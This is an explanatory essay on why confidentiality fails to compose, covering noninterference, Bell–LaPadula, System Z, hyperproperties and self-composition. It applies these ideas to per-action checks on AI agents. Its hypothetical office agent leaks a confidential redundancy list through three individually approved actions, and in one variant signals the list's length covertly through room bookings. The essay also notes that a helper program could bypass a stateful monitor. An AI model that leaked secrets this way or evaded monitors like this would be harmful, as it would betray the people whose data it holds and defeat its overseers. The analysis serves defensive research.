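# Why security and confidentiality properties fail to compose across sequences of actions

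## What does it mean for a system to keep a secret, and for that guarantee to compose?

Confidentiality, in computer security, is the requirement that secret information does not reach people who are not cleared to have it. A security property *composes* if a system built from parts that have the property also has it. Confidentiality often fails to compose. Two systems that each keep a secret can leak it when connected, and a program can take a series of steps that are each permitted but together reveal the secret to someone not cleared to have it. Researchers have studied this problem formally since the early 1980s, at first for military computers that held documents at several levels of classification. The same problem arises for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as opening a file or sending an email, because one way to constrain an agent is to check each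 action before it happens.

### States, actions and runs

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) models a computer as a finite-state machine. The machine's *state* is everything it holds at a given moment. An *action* (some authors write "command" or "input") is anything a user can submit. It moves the machine to a next state and returns an output. The machine is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A *run*, or trace, is one complete sequence of the machine's states or events. For an AI agent, people usually call this a trajectory.

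A policy must also specify who may learn what. The simplest scheme uses two labels, *High* for secret information and *Low* for public information, and gives users the same labels according to what they are cleared to see. Information may move from Low to High but never from High to Low. Real schemes can be more complex. *Language-Based Security* (Chong and Guo, 2024) gives the example of government labels that pair a level such as Top Secret with a compartment such as Nuclear or Cryptography. Two labels are enough to show why confidentiality can fail to compose.

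### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed the standard definition of a kept secret in 1982, in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They called it *noninterference*. Take any sequence of commands that users might give the machine, and delete every command that came from a High user. If the Low users' outputs stay the same, and this holds for every possible sequence, then the High users do not interfere with the Low users. In the notation of Bishop's *Table of Notation for Noninterference and Nondeducibility* (2026), slightly simplified:

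```
proj(s, cs, σ) = proj(s, π(cs), σ)
for every command sequence cs and every Low user s
```

Here σ is the starting state, π(cs) is the sequence cs without the High users' commands, and proj(s, cs, σ) is the part of the output that user s may see when the machine executes cs from σ. Rushby writes the condition as `test(α, a) = test(purge(α), a)`, where `α` is any sequence of actions, `a` is an action that a Low user performs afterwards, `test` is the output of `a`, and `purge` removes High users' actions, as π does. He describes it as an experiment in which the Low user performs `a`, looks at the result, and tries to work out whether anyone High was active during `α`.

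*Lecture 12, April 24* (2026), from Matt Bishop's course slides at UC Davis, describes a machine small enough to check by hand. Its state is one High bit and one Low bit. Its two commands are xor1, which flips both bits, and xor0, which leaves them unchanged. Heidi is a High user and Lucy is a Low user. After every command the machine outputs both bits, but Lucy sees only the Low one. The machine starts with High at 0 and Low at 1.

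| Run | Command | State afterwards (High, Low) | Lucy sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Heidi | Heidi: xor0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| | Lucy: xor1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| | Heidi: xor1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Without Heidi | Lucy: xor1 | (1, 0) | 0 |

Lucy sees 101 in one case and 0 in the other, so Heidi interferes with her. In the first case, Lucy gave one command, which turned her 1 into a 0. The 0 then turned back into a 1, so she can tell that someone else flipped the bits.

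Bishop then changes the machine. Heidi's commands now affect only the High bit and Lucy's only the Low bit, and each command outputs only the bit it acts on. The same three commands now produce a High 0, a Low 0 and a High 1. Lucy sees 0, and she still sees 0 when Heidi's commands are deleted. The definition covers every sequence of commands, so one matching pair proves little. The machine is secure because none of Heidi's commands affects Lucy's bit or adds to the output Lucy can see.

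Under Bishop's formula, Heidi interferes even if her commands only add to the Low user's output. In another variant from the same slides, the bits stay separate, but the machine prints both of them after every command. In a run of six commands, two of them Heidi's, the Low user sees 0001111, counting the starting value. Without Heidi's two commands she sees 00111. She can't tell what Heidi typed, only that the output is longer than her own commands account for. The same machine passes under Rushby's formula, because there a user observes only the results of her own actions. So the verdict depends on what the modeller counts as visible, and a proof of noninterference covers only those observations. Chong and Guo list things that a model may easily leave out, such as execution time, heat and energy consumption. Leaks through these routes are *covert channels*. Noninterference can rule them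 out if the modeller includes them in the observable behaviour, but the description of the system then becomes very complex, according to Purdue University's *Noninterference and nondeducability*.

### Secret commands and secret data

The 1982 definition protects what High users do, but not secrets already stored in the machine at the start. It compares two runs that start from the same state, with the same payroll on the disk, so a machine that printed the payroll for any Low user who asked would satisfy the definition.

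For an agent that reads a confidential file, the more useful version protects High data. Fredrikson, in *Lecture Notes on Information Flow*, states it for programs. Write ω₁ ≈ ω₂ when two states agree on all Low variables, whatever their High variables hold. A program satisfies noninterference when:

```
if ω₁ ≈ ω₂, and the program takes ω₁ to ω₁′ and ω₂ to ω₂′,
then ω₁′ ≈ ω₂′
```

One of Fredrikson's examples has a High variable x, which is either 0 or 1, and a Low variable y. The program sets y to 0 if x is 1, and to 1 otherwise. Anyone who reads y therefore knows x, although no instruction copies x. If both branches set y to 0, the program would comply because y would not depend on x. Chong and Guo trace the idea to Cohen's 1976 work on "strong dependency", in which an output depends on an input if two executions that differ only in that input produce different outputs.

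Both versions compare two runs, either with and without Heidi's commands or with x at 0 and x at 1. Lecture slides from the University of New South Wales (UNSW) make the comparison explicit in an equivalent form of the command version: any two sequences that become identical after the deletion must give the Low user identical observations. Theorists call a requirement that can relate runs to one another a *hyperproperty*.

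Noninterference is also very strict. A login prompt that answers "wrong password" reveals something about the stored password. Chong and Guo mention another example, displaying the last four digits of a credit card number. Useful systems have to release some information like this on purpose, and a deliberate, permitted release is called *declassification*. Noninterference is better read as a baseline that defines "no leak at all" than as a specification many products could meet.

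### Why control over access is not enough

Most computers protect secrets through access control, which sets rules on who may read and who may write each file. Chong and Guo note that access control does not capture what happens to information after access. An accountant with permission to open the payroll can paste it into a message to the whole company, because the rule on the payroll file applied only when she opened it.

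The Bell–LaPadula model, the most influential of the early formal models according to Rushby, closes this gap by restricting writing as well as reading. Low users may write to High files but not read them, and High users may not write to Low files. The accountant could no longer put High figures into a Low message. But UT Austin's *Policies and Channels* contains a scheme by which a High user can still signal to a Low one without breaking either rule. It relies on a command that creates a file at the creator's level, or does nothing if a file of that name already exists.

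To send a 0, the High user creates a file called F0. To send a 1, she does nothing. In both cases, the Low user then issues the same four commands: create F0, write 37 to it, read it, and destroy it. If the High user created F0, it is a High file and the Low user cannot read it. Otherwise, his own command created it as a Low file, and he reads 37. One bit has passed from High to Low, although the Low user has not read a High file and the High user has not written to a Low file. Because the last command destroys F0, they can repeat the process for the next bit and eventually send a whole document.

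Access rules can also be too strict. Noninterference allows a Low user to copy one High file onto another without seeing the contents, because the user learns nothing. Bell–LaPadula generally does not allow this, as slides from Purdue University point out. Noninterference is therefore not just a stricter form of access control.

Rushby objects more broadly that access control formulations describe a mechanism, so they offer no guidance where that mechanism is inadequate. It is easy to construct systems that follow the letter of the rules but are obviously insecure. Defenders reply that an implementation must be a "faithful representation" of the model, but Rushby answers that they never define "faithful". Noninterference instead states the goal and leaves the mechanism open.

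### Two meanings of composition

The word "composition" covers two different operations, and conflating them causes much confusion. One is connecting systems. An engineer wires the output of one machine to the input of another and asks whether the combined machine keeps the secrets that each machine kept by itself. The other is performing actions in sequence. Users or an agent may perform all the actions on a single machine, and the question is whether the whole sequence is secure when each action was acceptable alone.

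The best-known failure results are about connecting systems. Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s that connecting two systems, each secure under a version of noninterference, can produce an insecure one. This result doesn't automatically apply to schemes that approve an agent's actions one at a time, because a failure of connected systems can depend on how the connection works. In the counterexample that Bishop teaches, the leak needs message buffers of limited size and senders that have to wait when a buffer is full. A list of actions on a single machine may involve nothing similar.

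Some checks on single actions do guarantee security for whole sequences. Noninterference is itself a statement about whole sequences, and in 1984 Goguen and Meseguer followed it with an "unwinding theorem". In Rushby's version, three conditions on individual actions together guarantee noninterference for every sequence. Anyone applying McCullough's result to an agent's actions therefore has to show that the actions resemble connected systems in the respects that caused the failure, or find a separate argument about sequences.

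### The per-action check

A *per-action check* allows or blocks each action an agent proposes without considering the sequence as a whole. It could be a list of permitted commands, a person who clicks "approve", or a second model that evaluates the proposed action.

Suppose a manager asks an office agent to prepare Monday's team meeting. The agent opens a file in the personnel folder that lists planned redundancies. The check allows this because the manager is cleared to read the file and the agent works for the manager. The agent then includes the list in notes.txt, a file it writes in its own working folder. The check allows this too, since the agent routinely writes files there. Finally, the agent emails notes.txt to the team. The check allows the email because sending notes before the meeting is part of what the manager asked for, and the team now has the list.

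It is hard to say which approval was wrong, because the command to email notes.txt would be identical if the file contained an agenda. Fredrikson's definition still identifies the leak, because if we changed the names in the personnel file and had the agent do the same work again, the team would receive something different.

A check that opens notes.txt before letting it out would probably catch a list of names in plain text. It would not catch an agent that books the large meeting room if the list has more than ten names and the small room if it has fewer. Both bookings are ordinary, but a colleague who knows the agent's habit can tell from the calendar whether the list is long or short, just as a reader of y learned x. The check could instead record that the agent opened the personnel file and treat whatever the agent writes afterwards as secret. That may be a good idea, but it is no longer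 a per-action check, because the verdict on the email then depends on what happened two steps before.

For some policies, a sequence of approved actions always complies. If the agent must never run the delete command, and the check blocks that command each time, then no sequence of approved actions contains it. The rule that the team must not learn who is on the list is different, and the office agent broke it with three approved actions. We need to work out which policies are like the ban on deleting, and whether any check on single actions can make confidentiality work the same way.

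## If every state and every step is permitted, can the whole run still be insecure?

It can, and the best-known example is System Z, an imaginary machine that satisfies every requirement of the Bell–LaPadula model and still lets every user read every file. John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory invented it to criticise the model's definition of security. The example depends on more of the model than its two rules about reading and writing.

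### The Bell–LaPadula model

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula built the model at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor for the US government, in a burst of work that Bell (2005), in *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model*, dates to between 1972 and 1975. Its *subjects* are users and the programs that run for them, and its *objects* are files. Sandhu, in *System Z*, gives a compact version in which a state has two parts. F assigns a label to each subject and object, and M lists the kinds of access that each subject has to each object. A state is secure if two conditions hold for every subject s and object o:

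```
no read up:     if s has read access to o,  then F(s) ≥ F(o)
no write down:  if s has write access to o, then F(s) ≤ F(o)
```

The original model also distinguishes a subject's clearance from its current level, which may be lower, so someone with a High clearance can temporarily work at Low and write Low memos. It keeps a list of accesses in progress, separate from the permissions in M, and a third condition requires M to permit every access on that list.

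UC Davis' *Lecture 6, April 10* (2026) works through two requests to write to a Low file that a High subject is reading. The system grants the first, from a Low subject. It then refuses the second, from the High subject, because High information could flow down into the file. Each decision depends only on the request and the current state, not on how the system reached that state.

### What the Basic Security Theorem proves

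Bell and LaPadula call a system secure if every state it can reach is secure. Their Basic Security Theorem gives a way to establish this without listing all the states. The system must start in a secure state, and every action must meet two conditions under the labels in force after the action:

1. The action adds no access that breaks a rule.
2. The action withdraws any existing access that now breaks a rule.

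The proof is by induction. The starting state is secure by assumption. Suppose the system is in a secure state and performs an action that meets both conditions. The next state can be insecure only if it contains a forbidden access. A new forbidden access would break condition 1, and one left over from the previous state would break condition 2. So the next state is secure, and the same argument applies to each state after it.

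This result lets an engineer examine each kind of action once and learn something about runs of any length. Bell and LaPadula applied the method to Multics, a time-sharing operating system, with eleven rules for changing access. The get-read rule lets a subject read a file only if M contains the permission and the subject's clearance and current level are both at least as high as the file's label. The rule waives the current-level test for "trusted" subjects, whom the designers rely on not to pass secrets down. A successful request adds only the access that the rule has just tested, so the rule preserves security.

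John McLean, in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), argued that the theorem does nothing to show that a system is really secure. He reversed the writing rule so that subjects may write to files at or below their own level. A High subject can then copy secrets into an unclassified file or, in his example, the *Washington Post*. He kept the rest of the model and proved the same theorem by the same induction. Every action that meets the two conditions still leads from one "secure" state to another, even though the rules now allow subjects to leak secrets.

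The induction works for any test of single states, whether the test is good or bad. McLean adds, in fairness to Bell and LaPadula, that they seem to have claimed only that security is an inductive property. Others had promoted the theorem as a reason to trust systems built on the model.

### System Z

The reversed rule is a bad definition of a secure state, but System Z uses Bell and LaPadula's own definition unchanged. McLean first circulated the example on an Arpanet forum in 1986 and described it in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987). The machine starts in a secure state and has only one kind of action. Whenever a subject requests any access to an object, the machine lowers every subject and object to the lowest level, enters the permission in M, and grants the access.

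UC Davis illustrates this with one subject and one object. In the compact notation, the example looks like this:

| | F(s) | F(o) | Access of s to o | Secure state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Low | High | write | yes |
| After s asks to read o | Low | Low | read and write | yes |

At the start, s may write to the High file but not read it. After one request, s can read it, and the new state satisfies both rules because the two labels are now equal. Neither rule can fail again, because everything now has the same label. System Z is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, even though after the first request anyone can read any file by asking.

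McLean concluded that no adequate definition of a secure system can rest solely on secure states. A condition on states can at best describe an acceptable starting point, so a definition must also restrict how the system moves from one state to the next. He therefore defined a secure *action*, which cannot change both labels and accesses. A similar repair from UC Davis checks a new access against the labels in force before the action. System Z fails both versions, because s was Low and o was High when s requested access.

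But the repair is easy to get around by splitting the action in two. Suppose M already permits a Low subject to read the payroll, and only the payroll's High label prevents it. The system first lowers the label to Low while nobody has the file open. The Low subject then asks to read the file, which the new label allows. Both actions satisfy McLean's definition, and every state satisfies Bell and LaPadula's, yet the payroll has leaked. McLean himself wrote that allowing a file's label to be lowered while nobody is using it can obviously lead to breaches, and he called his own treatment of label changes too cavalier. He ended by doubting that a single general definition of security exists, and suggested working out what security means for each application separately.

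### The tranquility reply

Some defenders of the model replied that it had always assumed *tranquility*, the principle that labels do not change freely. McLean rejected this because the 1976 report on the model does not mention the principle and contains a rule that violates it. He also thought that a system that never relabelled anything would be too restrictive to use. Bell, in *Concerning “Modeling” of Computer Security* (1988), pointed out that tranquility appears in an earlier report, the first on the model, from 1973.

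Whether tranquility excludes System Z depends on the version. *Strong tranquility* means that labels never change during the life of the system, which rules System Z out. *Weak tranquility* has at least two definitions. Bell's definition allows a file's label to change only when a subject with the authority to change it requests the change, so whether it excludes System Z depends on who has that authority and how well they use it. UC Davis's definition bans label changes that violate the reading or writing rule. System Z complies with it because no access can violate either rule after a mass downgrade.

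Sandhu describes the model with fixed labels as intuitively secure, which slightly overstates its security. In the file-creation trick described earlier, a High user signals to a Low user without anyone changing the label of an existing file.

Bell also objected more broadly that the model defined "security" as three listed properties and never claimed to cover everything the word suggests. In his view, McLean had shown only that two definitions differ, and anyone who dislikes mass downgrades can add a rule against them. Some designers want a mass downgrade. Bell describes a computer that forward observers carry on their backs. If the enemy is about to capture them, the computer overwrites every file and then relabels everything as unclassified. The model isn't detailed enough to distinguish this overwriting from ordinary writing, so only the relabelling stands out.

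This example is a good defence of the mass downgrade, but it also shows a limit of the model. Whether a mass downgrade is harmless, as in the emergency wipe, or harmful, as in System Z, depends on what happened before the relabelling. The model's states consist of labels and accesses, so they don't record that history.

Bell also objected that McLean had drawn a universal conclusion from one example, and he seems to be right. If each state also stored the label each file had at the start, and the test compared readers with that original label, System Z would fail at its first request. The emergency wipe would fail too, unless the state also recorded that the computer had overwritten the files. McLean's conclusion holds for states that contain only current labels and accesses. Whether it holds for every definition based on states depends on how much of the past one counts as part of the state.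 In his 2005 retrospective, Bell still credits the model with providing conceptual tools for designing secure systems and helping to identify lasting principles.

### When the order of actions matters

Even when file labels are fixed, a run can be insecure if a subject can change its own level. In a variant that Sandhu calls the *low water mark*, a subject may lower its level if it gives up read access to any file that is now above it. A program could work at High, read the payroll, close it, drop to Low, and write to a Low file. Every state is permitted, because the program never has read access to a High file and write access to a Low one at the same moment. But the program may still hold payroll data when it writes to the Low file. Sandhu lists memory, cache and processor registers among the places where the data could survive. McLean had noticed the same difficulty, and suggested that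 the writing rule makes sense only if programs retain what they read until their level changes and then lose it.

In the *high water mark* variant, a subject's level can only rise, and when it does, the subject loses write access to lower files. Sandhu reports that people consider this version secure. A program that has read the payroll stays at High, so its current level is also a record of its past. Testing one state at a time still works here because each state contains the relevant history.

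Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a simpler policy of this kind: the system may not write to the network after reading from a file. Write t for a run and t[i] for its state at step i. In words, their formula is:

```
t complies if there are no steps i < j such that
t[i] is a file read and t[j] is a network write
```

Suppose an agent must look up a figure in a local spreadsheet and send a request to a weather service. The run complies if the agent sends the request before opening the spreadsheet, but breaks the policy if it opens the spreadsheet first. A run that contains only one of these actions always complies.

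A check that examines only the proposed action must give the same verdict on the weather request in both orders. If it allows both actions, it misses the violation, but if it blocks all file reads or all network writes, it wrongly blocks an action in the compliant run. So no check of this kind matches the policy exactly, however well it analyzes spreadsheets or requests.

One remembered bit is enough to repair it:

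```
at the start:        seen = 0
on a file read:      allow it and set seen = 1
on a network write:  allow it if seen = 0, otherwise block it
```

An induction much like Bell and LaPadula's shows that the repaired check blocks a network write exactly when a file read came before it. At the start, `seen` is 0 and the run contains no file read. After each action, `seen` is 1 if and only if the run so far contains a file read, because a read sets the bit and nothing resets it. This turns a rule about the order of two actions into a rule about a single state, that no network write may happen while `seen` is 1.

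The argument assumes that every read and write passes through the check and that the whole system shares one bit. If the agent can start a helper program with its own fresh bit and pass it the contents of the spreadsheet, the helper can send them out.

The policy is also much cruder than confidentiality. It would have stopped the office agent from emailing the list of redundancies, since the agent had opened the personnel file two steps earlier, but it would also stop an agent that had opened only last week's agenda. And if the manager had typed the names into the agent's instructions, the agent could have emailed them without reading any file, and so without violating the policy.

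### Safety and liveness

The read-then-write policy is a *trace property*, a requirement that each run meets or breaks by itself. It also belongs to the class that computer scientists call *safety properties*. The term is technical and has little to do with safety in the everyday sense. Its counterpart is *liveness*, for which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, proposed a formal definition. In words, the two definitions are:

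```
safety:    every run that breaks the policy has a finite beginning m
           such that all runs beginning with m break the policy

liveness:  every finite sequence m is the beginning
           of some run that meets the policy
```

A safety property forbids some "bad thing", which Clarkson and Schneider describe as something an observer can detect in finite time and no later event can undo. For the read-then-write policy, the bad thing is a network write that follows a file read. Access control is also a safety property, because an operation without the necessary rights is a violation as soon as it occurs.

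Bell and LaPadula's definition of a secure system is also a safety property, because a run violates it as soon as it reaches an insecure state. System Z satisfies this property, and induction is the right kind of proof for it. But the property doesn't rule out what people cared about preventing, which was a Low user reading what had been a High file.

A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Clarkson and Schneider's example is guaranteed service, the requirement that every request eventually gets a response. An agent that has ignored a customer for a week has not yet broken this requirement, because it could still reply. No check on a single action can identify the step at which the agent failed. Adding a one-day deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, which is violated when the deadline passes without a response.

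Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose an agent must answer every support ticket before closing it, and must eventually answer every ticket. The first requirement is the safety part, and a step-by-step check can prevent the agent from violating it. The second is the liveness part.

Step-by-step checking therefore works when the forbidden condition is visible in the state and the state records enough history. The amount of history needed depends on the policy. One bit was enough for reads and writes, but a limit of five emails per run needs a counter, and a rule that the agent may email only people who have written to it needs a growing list of addresses. For some policies, the state might have to include everything that has happened so far, and a check that consults all of that is no longer a per-action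 check in any useful sense. Even with more memory, a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it cannot enforce anything beyond safety properties, as Schneider later showed.

Predicting, before a run begins, whether any sequence of permitted commands could cause a leak is a separate and harder problem. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), studied systems whose commands can change the access matrix itself, and asked whether a subject could ever acquire a particular right to an object. They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system in their general model, although algorithms exist for restricted cases. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected an error in a proof about one of those cases. A check that runs alongside the system doesn't have to solve this problem, because it can block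 the command that would grant the right when that command is issued.

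## Why can confidentiality not be checked on one run at a time?

Suppose a log of the office agent's work shows that it opened the list of redundancies and then booked the large meeting room. The booking is a leak if the agent chooses the room by the length of the list, but not if it always books the large one. The log could be the same in either case, so nobody can tell from it alone whether there was a leak, even if it records every step. We would also have to know what the agent would have done in a different run, with a shorter list.

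### Properties of runs and properties of systems

Clarkson and Schneider developed the theory of hyperproperties for requirements of this kind. They model a system as the set T of all the runs it can produce. Every run is infinite, and if a program stops, its last state simply repeats forever. A trace property P is also a set of runs, namely those that comply with it. A system satisfies P if all its runs belong to that set:

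```
T satisfies P when T ⊆ P
```

The read-then-write policy, for example, is the set of all runs in which no network write follows a file read. We can test a system against it by checking each run separately and rejecting the system if any run breaks the policy.

A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs. Since each set of runs is a possible system, H amounts to a list of permitted systems:

```
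T satisfies H when T ∈ H
```

Whether a system satisfies H now depends on T as a whole. A system that can produce runs a and b may satisfy H even though a system that can produce only a does not.

We can turn any trace property into a hyperproperty by listing all the systems that satisfy it. Those are the systems whose runs all belong to P, so the list consists of every subset of P, which mathematicians call the *powerset* of P. Clarkson and Schneider call this list the *lift* of P. Suppose that only three runs a, b and c are conceivable, and that P permits a and b. Its lift is:

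```
{ {}, {a}, {b}, {a, b} }
```

The empty set is there for mathematical convenience, since a system must have at least one run.

Most hyperproperties are not lifts. With three conceivable runs, there are 2³ = 8 trace properties but 2⁸ = 256 hyperproperties, so 248 hyperproperties are not the lift of any trace property. One example is { {a, b} }, which permits only the system whose possible runs are exactly a and b. It is not a lift because any lift that contains {a, b} also contains {a}.

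In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a mean response time of less than one second in each run is a trace property, but a mean of less than one second over all runs is not, because a slow run is acceptable if the other runs are fast enough.

### Removing runs can create a leak

If a system satisfies a trace property, so does any system that has only some of its runs. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, used this fact to prove that confidentiality is not a trace property. His requirement is that anything Low users might see must be compatible with anything High users might do. The argument has three steps:

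1. Take a system that can produce every conceivable sequence of inputs and outputs. It meets the requirement, because any Low behaviour can occur alongside any High behaviour.
2. Keep only the runs in which each High input reappears as the next Low output. This smaller system passes every secret straight to Low users, so it breaks the requirement.
3. If the requirement were a trace property, every run of the large system would comply with it. The smaller system has no other runs, so it would comply too, which contradicts step 2.

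Clarkson and Schneider use a smaller example. A system holds a secret bit h and may output 0, 1 or the value of h. If we write each run as the value of h followed by the output, the system has four possible runs. A second system always outputs h and has only two:

```
may output 0, 1 or h:   (0,0)  (0,1)  (1,0)  (1,1)
always outputs h:       (0,0)                (1,1)
```

In the first system, an observer who sees a 1 can't rule out either value of h, but in the second, the output always equals h. The second system leaks h because it lacks the runs (0,1) and (1,0), even though both of its runs are also runs of the first. A check that examines only the run (1,1) must give the same verdict for both systems, so it either misses the leak in the second or wrongly reports one in the first.

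Programmers often remove runs when they write a program, by settling choices that the specification left open. This is called *refinement*. The finished program can do only what the specification allowed, so it keeps every trace property the specification had, but it may not keep confidentiality. For example, a program that always outputs the secret h is a correct refinement of a specification that allows 0, 1 or h. A proof that a design is secure therefore doesn't automatically carry over to the code.

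The first system is also secure only under a *possibilistic* definition, one that considers what is possible but ignores how probable it is. If the system picks among its three options with equal probability, the output equals h two times out of three, which gives an observer a useful clue about h. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, point out that an adversary who can influence the choice in a program with the same three options could use it to leak information.

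McLean considered a trace property that might approximate confidentiality: a run is secure if knowing its Low events doesn't help anyone work out its High inputs. Making that precise would require tools from Kolmogorov complexity, which measures a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He objected that this would lose the simplicity that makes possibilistic definitions attractive.

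A rule about single runs can guarantee confidentiality, but only by also excluding some systems that are confidential. For example, "the Low output is always 0" is a trace property, and any system that satisfies it keeps h secret. But the rule excludes a system that always outputs 1, which also keeps h secret.

Clarkson and Schneider report that every information-flow policy they investigated was a hyperproperty and not a trace property. They don't claim to have proved this for all such policies, since there is no universally accepted definition of an information-flow policy.

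### Two definitions for systems that make choices

The 1982 definition of noninterference assumes a deterministic machine. Many real systems can respond differently to the same inputs, for example because a scheduler varies the order of tasks. Researchers have proposed several definitions for such systems, and two of them differ in a way that affects how they can be checked.

*Observational determinism* requires the system to look deterministic to Low users. Clarkson and Schneider write it as follows, based on a definition by Zdancewic and Myers:

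```
for all runs t and t′ in T:
    if t[0] =L t′[0], then t ≈L t′
```

Here t[0] is the first state of t, =L means that two states look the same to a Low user, and ≈L means that two whole runs look the same to her. The formula relates two runs, and says that if a Low user can't tell them apart at the start, she must not be able to tell them apart later.

*Generalized noninterference* comes from McCullough. In McLean's version of it:

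```
for all runs t1 and t2 in T, there is a run t3 in T such that:
    t3 has the same High inputs as t1, and
    t3 has the same Low inputs and outputs as t2
```

The formula relates three runs. For any two runs, the system must have a run that combines the High inputs of the first with the Low events of the second. A Low user who observes t2 therefore can't rule out any of the High inputs that occur in the system's runs.

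We can try both definitions on the example, treating h as a High input:

| System | Runs | Observational determinism | Generalized noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 0 | (0,0) (1,0) | satisfied | satisfied |
| May output 0, 1 or h | (0,0) (0,1) (1,0) (1,1) | violated | satisfied |
| Always outputs h | (0,0) (1,1) | violated | violated |

The system that always outputs h violates generalized noninterference because combining h = 0 from its first run with the output 1 from its second gives (0,1), which is not one of its runs. The system with three options has all four combinations, so it satisfies generalized noninterference. But it violates observational determinism, because a Low user may see 0 in one run and 1 in another even though the two runs looked the same to her at the start.

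Observational determinism also excludes a system that ignores h and tosses a coin, so it may seem too strict. But this system has the same four runs as the system with three options, so no definition based on sets of runs can distinguish the two unless the runs also record how the system made its choice.

Clarkson and Schneider give two reasons to allow this kind of visible variation. A scheduler can harmlessly vary the order of tasks if secrets can't influence its choices, and a modeller who doesn't know the exact probabilities may want to say only that several outcomes are possible.

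Observational determinism has the advantage of surviving refinement. If every pair of runs in a set matches, every pair still matches after refinement removes some runs. Generalized noninterference can fail after refinement, because the removed runs may include t3. It can also fail for a system built by connecting two systems that satisfy it.

Neither definition rules out every leak. Zdancewic and Myers's version of observational determinism allows a program to leak information through whether it terminates. Clarkson and colleagues give the program `while h > 0 do h := h − 1`, which satisfies observational determinism but takes longer for larger values of h.

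### How many runs does it take to show a violation?

A violation of a safety property can be detected from one finite beginning of a run. Clarkson and Schneider extend this idea to *hypersafety*, where a violation can be detected from a finite set of finite beginnings. Any system that can produce all the beginnings in the set violates the requirement, whatever else it can do. If k beginnings are always enough to show a violation, the requirement is *k-safety*, so ordinary safety is 1-safety.

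Observational determinism is a 2-safety property, meaning that two finite runs are enough to show a violation. Suppose a tester runs a system that always outputs the secret h, once with h = 0 and once with h = 1, and sees a 0 and then a 1. Neither run alone shows a violation, but the pair does, because no later event or further run can make their outputs match. Fredrikson's definition of noninterference for deterministic programs also needs two runs.

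Checking other policies requires comparing more than two runs. *Secret sharing* splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. Suppose each run of a system outputs one share, and the policy is that the system must not output all k shares across its runs. With k = 3, it takes three runs to show a violation. If the policy has to cover secret-sharing schemes of every size, no fixed number of runs is enough to show every violation, although each violation can be shown with a finite number of runs.

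No finite set of observed runs can refute generalized noninterference. Suppose a tester does a thousand runs of the system that always outputs h, and sees only (0,0) and (1,1). The definition also requires a run (0,1), but as far as she can tell, that run could appear next time. However many runs she collects, a system that satisfies the definition could have produced them all. She would have good statistical grounds to suspect a violation, but no proof. Someone who can read the program and work out all its possible runs can prove that (0,1) is missing.

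Clarkson and Schneider call requirements like this *hyperliveness*, by analogy with liveness. A property is a liveness property if any finite beginning of a run can be extended to a run that complies. Hyperliveness applies the same idea to sets of runs, so any finite set of beginnings can be extended to a system that complies. They show that possibilistic information-flow policies in general are hyperliveness properties.

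### Comparing two copies of a program

Tools that check ordinary safety properties look at one run at a time, but they can still check a 2-safety requirement if one run of a larger program represents two runs of the original. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, developed this method, which works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the program and rename its variables, so that x becomes x′ and the copies share nothing.
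2. Give both copies the same Low inputs, but allow their High inputs to differ.
3. Run both copies.
4. Check that their Low outputs are equal.

The last step tests a single state of the combined program, so we no longer need to compare separate runs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same method works for any k-safety requirement if we use k copies of the program.

Shemer, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2019), in *Property Directed Self Composition*, illustrate it with a short program that inserts a secret number h into a sorted array A of length len. In slightly simplified form, with i starting at 0, its four numbered lines are:

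```
1: while (i < len and A[i] < h)  i = i + 1
2: insert h into A at position i, and set len = len + 1
3: while (i < len)  i = i + 1
4: return i
```

The original array and its length are Low, and h is High. The Low user sees only the number that the program returns, not the changed array. The requirement on the two copies is:

```
if A = A′ and len = len′ at the start,
then i = i′ at the end
```

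Take the array 10, 20, 30 and run one copy with h = 5 and the other with h = 25:

| | Copy with h = 5 | Copy with h = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| After line 1 | i = 0, len = 3 | i′ = 2, len′ = 3 |
| After line 2 | i = 0, len = 4 | i′ = 2, len′ = 4 |
| After line 3 | i = 4, len = 4 | i′ = 4, len′ = 4 |
| Line 4 returns | 4 | 4 |

After line 1, i reveals where h belongs in the array. Line 3 removes this information by counting up to the end regardless of h's value. Without line 3, the copies would return 0 and 2, and the check would fail.

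One matching pair is only a test, so to prove that the program is secure, we need an argument that covers all arrays and all secrets. Here, line 1 can't raise i above the original length, line 2 increases the length by one, and line 3 raises i until it equals the new length. Both copies therefore return the original length plus one, which doesn't depend on h.

Self-composition judges a program by what it does, not by how its instructions look. Many other tools use type systems, which label each variable High or Low and reject programs that put High data into Low variables. They reject this program, although its final output is always 0:

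```
output := secret
output := 0
```

Self-composition correctly accepts the program if the Low user sees only the final output. The method is sound and complete, so the check on the combined program succeeds exactly when the original is secure. But no algorithm can carry out the check for every program.

The method can also handle declassification. Barthe and colleagues consider a program that compares a user's typed code with a secret PIN and reveals whether they match. Two copies with different PINs may give different answers, so the program fails the basic test. To permit this release, we compare only pairs of runs in which the typed code matches the PIN in both runs or in neither. If the outputs still differ, the program has revealed more than whether the code matches.

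The main practical difficulty is size, since a program with 1,000 states can have up to a million pairs of states. As *Model Counting Modulo Theories* recounts, Terauchi and Aiken found that the safety-checking tools of their day could not verify many realistic self-composed programs efficiently, or at all.

 According to *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), they blamed the symmetry and redundancy of a program that contains everything twice.

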